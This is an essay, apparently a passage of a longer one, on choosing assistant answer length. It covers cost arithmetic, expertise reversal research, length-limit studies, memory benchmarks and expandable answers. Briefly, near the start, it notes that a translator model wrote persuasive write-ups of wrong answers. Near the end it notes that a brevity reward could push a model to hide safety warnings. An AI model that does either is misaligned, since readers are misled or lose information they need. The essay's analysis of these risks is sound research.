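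Nobody tested whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. Kim and Lee report only that the translator's text generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. About 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator wrote those up as well. In theory, an ideal training process would end with a verifier that rejects every wrong answer. But a reader might accept a tidy argument for a wrong answer, as people often did with Theta's explanations.

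The translated solution may also differ from how the solver reached its answer. That doesn't matter to a reader who can check each step, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. It matters more for a medical or legal answer, where a reader can't verify everything and may want to know what the answer really depended on.

### Rewarding time saved on checking

Kirchner and colleagues recorded how long people took to judge solutions but used those times only to evaluate the finished models. During training, they used the verifier's score as a proxy for human effort, as did Kim and Lee. A developer could go further by training a model on timed judgments like these to predict checking time, then subtracting the value of the predicted time from the reward.

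Because people can save time by not checking, the reward would also have to count the mistakes they missed:

cost of checking = w·T + p·q·H

Here w is the value of the reader's time, T is the time spent checking, p is the share of answers that are wrong, q is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts, and H is the harm from acting on a wrong answer. The figures below are invented, using p = 0.1 and w = $30 an hour.

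| Explanation | Checking time | Wrong answers accepted | Cost if H is $2 | Cost if H is $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 20 s | 50% | 27¢ | 67¢ |
| Step by step | 35 s | 30% | 35¢ | 59¢ |

The brief explanation is better when a mistake costs $2, but the step-by-step one is better when a mistake costs $10. If the reward were based only on checking time, the brief explanation would score higher in both cases.

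## Whether one length setting can serve different readers

A single length penalty values every reader's time equally. In the earlier worked example, the long answer takes 70 seconds more to read than the short one and is worth 40 cents more to any reader. Suppose a developer serves equal numbers of readers whose time is worth $15 and $30 an hour, and sets the penalty at the average, $22.50 an hour.

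| Value of time | Cost of the extra 70 seconds | Net gain from the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| $15 an hour | 29¢ | +11¢ |
| $22.50 an hour (the penalty) | 44¢ | −4¢ |
| $30 an hour | 58¢ | −18¢ |

At the average price the short answer is better, so both readers get it, and the $15 reader misses out on 11 cents. If everyone has to get the same answer, the average is still the best price to use, because the long answer would cost the $30 reader more than the $15 reader gained. But the length one reader gets then depends on who else uses the product. If three-quarters of the readers were at $15, the average would fall to $18.75 and the extra text would cost 36 cents, so everyone would get the long answer, which would leave the $30 readers worse off.

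Charging for each reader's time at its own rate would solve this example, but readers also differ in how fast they read and what they already know. Someone who reads 150 words a minute needs 112 seconds for the additional 280 words, which costs 47 cents at $15 an hour. This reader is better off with the short answer, even though a faster reader whose time is also worth $15 an hour should get the long one. A reader who already knows what the extra text explains gains nothing from it, but may have to read some of it to find that out.

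The benefit of extra text also depends on the reader's stakes and purpose. If the text saves one reader in a hundred from a $40 mistake, it is worth 40 cents per reader on average. If the mistake would cost $400, the text is worth $4, and even the $30 reader should read it. Someone who wants to understand a tax rule may need an explanation that someone filling in one box on the form doesn't need.

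### Explanations that help novices and hinder experts

Research on teaching provides some of the best evidence that the same explanation can help one person and hinder another. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. According to *Rethinking pre-training*, a paper on preparing learners before a lesson, novices need detailed guidance to build a mental model of a subject, but people who already have one may find the same guidance redundant and distracting.

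The studies closest to answer length compared more and less elaborated versions of a text. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* reports that readers who knew little about the subject understood the more elaborated version better, while knowledgeable readers understood the less elaborated one better. In a related experiment, adding a long written explanation to an equation didn't help advanced students, because they could already understand the equation by itself.

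In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary for teachers from Learning and the Brain, teaching with more support rather than less raised learning by 0.505 standard deviations among people with little prior knowledge and lowered it by 0.428 among people with a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, a novice with more support would outscore a novice with less about 64% of the time, and an expert with less support would outscore an expert with more about 62% of the time.

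In an experiment with equal numbers of novices and experts, those two effects would nearly cancel, leaving an average benefit of about 0.04 standard deviations. A researcher who looked only at the average could conclude that support hardly matters, although it affected both groups substantially. A developer who tests a longer default response length on all of a product's users at once could make the same mistake.

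Support in these studies can mean more structure or worked examples as well as more words, so it isn't the same as length. The pattern is also less regular than the averages suggest. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples*, a study of primary school science, describes the findings on expertise reversal as contradictory and cites research in which worked examples helped the more knowledgeable students most. *Learning From Multiple Representations* cites a refinement of the theory in which people with some knowledge gain most from support, because complete beginners may not understand enough to use it. For example, a longer answer that explains diabetes in terms of insulin won't help much if the reader has never heard of insulin.

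### What people want from an assistant

Experts may mind extra explanation from an assistant less than the classroom results suggest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, review studies of how people react to different styles of answer. In one study, novices felt they learned more from a laptop-buying chatbot when it explained each technical term in a sentence, while experts showed no difference on any measure. In another, people new to a research topic found plain-language summaries easier and more valuable, while people who knew the topic rated all the versions about the same.

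One possible reason is that an expert can easily skip a one-sentence definition, while a student in a lesson has to sit through it. Experts might also learn less without noticing, which both studies leave open because they measured how people felt.

The length people want can depend as much on the occasion as on the person. In a study of a working voice assistant, people found shorter replies at least as efficient for most requests and about as helpful. But they found bare confirmations least helpful when they set timers and reminders, perhaps because they wanted to hear that the assistant had got the time right. Personality did not predict the length people preferred. In another study, a wordier restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision if they were dining with friends, but not if they were dining alone. A developer therefore couldn't rely on a user's profile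 to choose a length, because the same person may want more detail on some occasions than on others.

### Why a word count is the wrong unit

Fifty words can be too many for a yes-or-no question and too few for a question about a contract. Wang and colleagues' guidelines therefore have raters score verbosity from 1 to 5 relative to what the prompt calls for, so two answers of the same length can get different ratings. For a yes-or-no question, a plain "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and explains the "yes" is verbose, even if it is only two sentences long.

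A verbosity rating of 5 doesn't distinguish repetition from rich detail. Raters mark down irrelevant or repeated material under clarity, and missing information under completeness. When they choose between two answers, they normally give verbosity no direct weight, and slightly prefer the shorter answer only if the two are otherwise tied. Yet 31.2% of their written reasons contained a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "comprehensive". Some raters may have used those words to describe missing content, but they were evidently considering length and detail.

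Judging length against the prompt handles differences between questions better than differences between readers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could reasonably be answered in a few sentences, a few paragraphs or several pages. The right length depends on details the prompt may not mention, such as whether the person is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a phone or laptop.

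A shorter answer also doesn't necessarily do better at leaving out what the reader doesn't need. The pattern described earlier for GPT-5 held for most of the ten models that Kim and Kim tested. Documents with only the relevant facts made answers shorter but, on the simplest questions, hardly more selective. A reader who picks a shorter setting may get the same unwanted topics in fewer words.

### Telling a model how much to write

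Users can state a length limit in the request itself, but the leading models of 2024 often exceeded it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tested this by adding a word limit to each of 802 prompts. The limit was the length of the shortest answer that three strong models had given to the original prompt. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37%, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceeded it only 7% of the time.

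The researchers then used stated length limits to change what the model learns from a preference label. Suppose raters preferred a 300-word answer to a 150-word one. The researchers add this pair to the training data twice, each time with a different limit in the prompt. The long answer still wins when the limit is 310 words, but the short one wins when the limit is 200, because the long answer exceeds it. The model thus learns that the better answer depends on how much the person asked for.

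After ordinary preference training, Llama-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, broke the length limits 65.8% of the time. Adding the new pairs to the training reduced this to 7.1%. The correction by Park and colleagues described earlier, which works as a length penalty, reduced it only to 45% at the stronger of two settings. A penalty makes answers shorter in general but doesn't teach the model to match the length a particular person wants.

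An answer can stay within a length limit and still not be useful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help with handwriting. With a 20-word limit, a model trained this way wrote 12 words offering to help but gave no advice. With a 40-word limit, it used 31 words to suggest regular practice, attention to posture and grip, and guidelines to keep the writing straight. With no limit, it wrote 456 words. Someone who wanted a quick tip might ask for 20 words without knowing that a 31-word answer would be far more useful.

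Current models still have trouble being brief, even when told that the user wants brevity. Li and colleagues tested four assistants, one of them built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one condition told them exactly which setting a user preferred. The "Terse" setting required the answer or next action in the first sentence, at most one supporting point and no summary. It was among the five settings that the assistants followed least well. Another model judged that 60% of replies matched the setting across those five, compared with 95% across the other 25. On three of the five, including "Terse", the typical fault was adding reasons or options that the user didn't want.

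### Settings that someone else chooses

A length setting saves users from repeating an instruction in every request. In 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a verbosity setting that developers can set to low, medium or high. A company that builds a medical app on such a model could choose "low" for everyone, including patients who need a term explained. It could instead let users choose, but then they would have to work out which level suits them.

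A provider can also include a rule about length in the standing instructions its model receives before each conversation. In its instructions for Claude 3, Anthropic asked for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex, open-ended ones. As of 2024, the researchers who tested length limits knew of no systematic evaluation of such instructions. This rule avoids the worst effects of a fixed word count, but a nurse and a patient may use the same words to ask what a blood test measures, and a rule based only on the question would give them answers of the same length.

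### Remembering a reader's preference

An assistant could instead learn from how each person reacts, so that nobody has to find a setting. Li and colleagues built a benchmark to test this with four simulated users, each based on a character from *The Big Bang Theory* or *The Office* and renamed so that the assistants couldn't recognise the character. Each user has preferences on 14 matters, including how much to say and whether to explain technical terms, with separate preferences for work and personal life. Over 99 sessions representing four months, the assistant has to infer these preferences from the user's reactions, and five of each user's preferences change during that time.

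Choosing settings at random would be right 45.2% of the time. Assistants without memory chose correctly 49.6% of the time, and three memory systems that search past conversations did no better, at about 50%. A simpler system that keeps its notes in one file and shows the assistant the whole file reached 59.2%.

The search systems usually failed to bring up the relevant reaction. In a sample of what the assistants saw before choosing, a usable preference appeared in 7 of 334 cases with the search systems and in 60 of 111 with the file. For example, a user might have objected to an unprompted reminder. When a similar situation arose later, one search system found the reminder but not the objection.

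When preferences differed between work and personal life, assistants using the file did worse than assistants with no memory, getting both settings right 14.4% of the time compared with 21.8%. In about 27% of these pairs of settings, they applied the setting from one part of life to the other. If someone wanted terse answers at work, such an assistant might also give a terse answer about a relative's illness.

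Because the users were simulated, these results measure how well an assistant can learn a preference that researchers assigned, not whether real people would benefit. A remembered preference may also differ from what a reader needs. For example, a patient who is short of time may keep rewarding brief answers until one leaves out an important detail.

### A short answer that can expand

An expandable answer lets readers choose the length after they have seen a short version. In the worked example, they first get the 120-word version, a line describing what the other 280 words cover, and a button to show them. The $15 reader opens the rest and gains 11 cents, while the $30 reader stops at the short version.

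Deciding whether to open it also takes time. If each reader takes five seconds, that costs the $15 reader 2 cents and the $30 reader 4 cents, leaving the pair about 5 cents better off than if both got the short answer. If each takes more than about nine seconds, the button leaves the pair worse off. The description therefore has to be short and specific. Most readers can decide at a glance whether they need "What to do if you missed the deadline", but they have to guess what "More details" contains.

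An expandable answer also suits readers with different prior knowledge, since an expert can leave a definition closed and a novice can open it. It requires no personal data, and it works even if the reader isn't the person who wrote the prompt, provided the answer stays expandable when someone forwards it. Pasting it into an ordinary email would either lose the hidden text or show it all.

The main danger of hiding detail is that people won't open something they need. In the experiment with Theta, for example, most people never clicked a link to a source. A warning about a drug interaction should therefore be visible even if most readers won't need it. The model has to identify such warnings correctly, and a reward that favours a short visible answer would push it towards hiding them.

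### Who does the work of choosing

The best argument for a single default is that most people never have to think about it. If finding and adjusting a length setting takes two minutes, it costs the $15 reader 50 cents, which the better answers would repay after five questions like the one in the example. The $30 reader, whom the short default already suits, would spend a dollar for nothing. Occasional users may sensibly leave the setting alone, so a developer should choose the default as if many of them will never change it.

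A length control lets users apply knowledge that the developer lacks. They may know, for example, that a meeting starts in three minutes or that a wrong answer would mean losing a deposit. But to choose well, they also have to know what a shorter answer would leave out. A novice who has never heard of a common exception can't tell that the short answer omits it, even though novices benefit most from extra explanation.

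People can also choose a longer answer for a bad reason. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that someone who turns the setting up may gain reassurance but not better judgment. And when a user asks for a nine-page report to forward to colleagues, the user sets the length of something only the colleagues will read.

For these reasons, an adaptive default with an expandable answer looks more promising than a length setting that users have to find themselves. It requires less effort from people who are happy with the default and lets others choose the length of each answer. This judgment rests on the arithmetic above and on experiments about related questions, since none of the studies discussed here compared the two designs with real readers.

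### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would randomly assign people to a fixed default length, a length setting they can adjust, an assistant that remembers their preferences, or answers they can expand. The default would need to be well chosen, because a bad one would make all the alternatives look good. Participants would use the answers for real tasks, such as completing a form or fixing a program, and the experimenters would record how well they did.

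The experimenters would also have to count all the time people spend, including time on settings, hidden sections, follow-up questions and corrections. They should include everyone assigned to the adjustable setting, even those who never touch it, because the setting's effect in practice includes its effect on them. The automatic scores developers often use can't replace these measurements. Even on length-controlled AlpacaEval, one model's win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length limit in the prompt.

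Participants should first take a short test of prior knowledge, and the sample should include slow readers and people with little experience of the subject. The analysis should use the full range of test scores. *The influence of the order and congruency*, a study of learning from correct and incorrect examples, notes that some researchers split people at the middle score into "novices" and "experts". Such a split can make a real difference between readers harder to detect, especially if everyone in the sample has similar prior knowledge.

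The experimenters could also test whether people know what length they need. They could ask each person to choose a short or a long answer, then toss a coin to decide whether to give them that answer or the other. If people finish their tasks faster and with fewer mistakes when they get their choice, a length control gives the assistant useful information. If they are happier with their choice but do no better, the control reflects taste, and a developer would have to decide how much weight to give that. The results could also differ by prior knowledge, with experts choosing well and novices choosing no better than chance.
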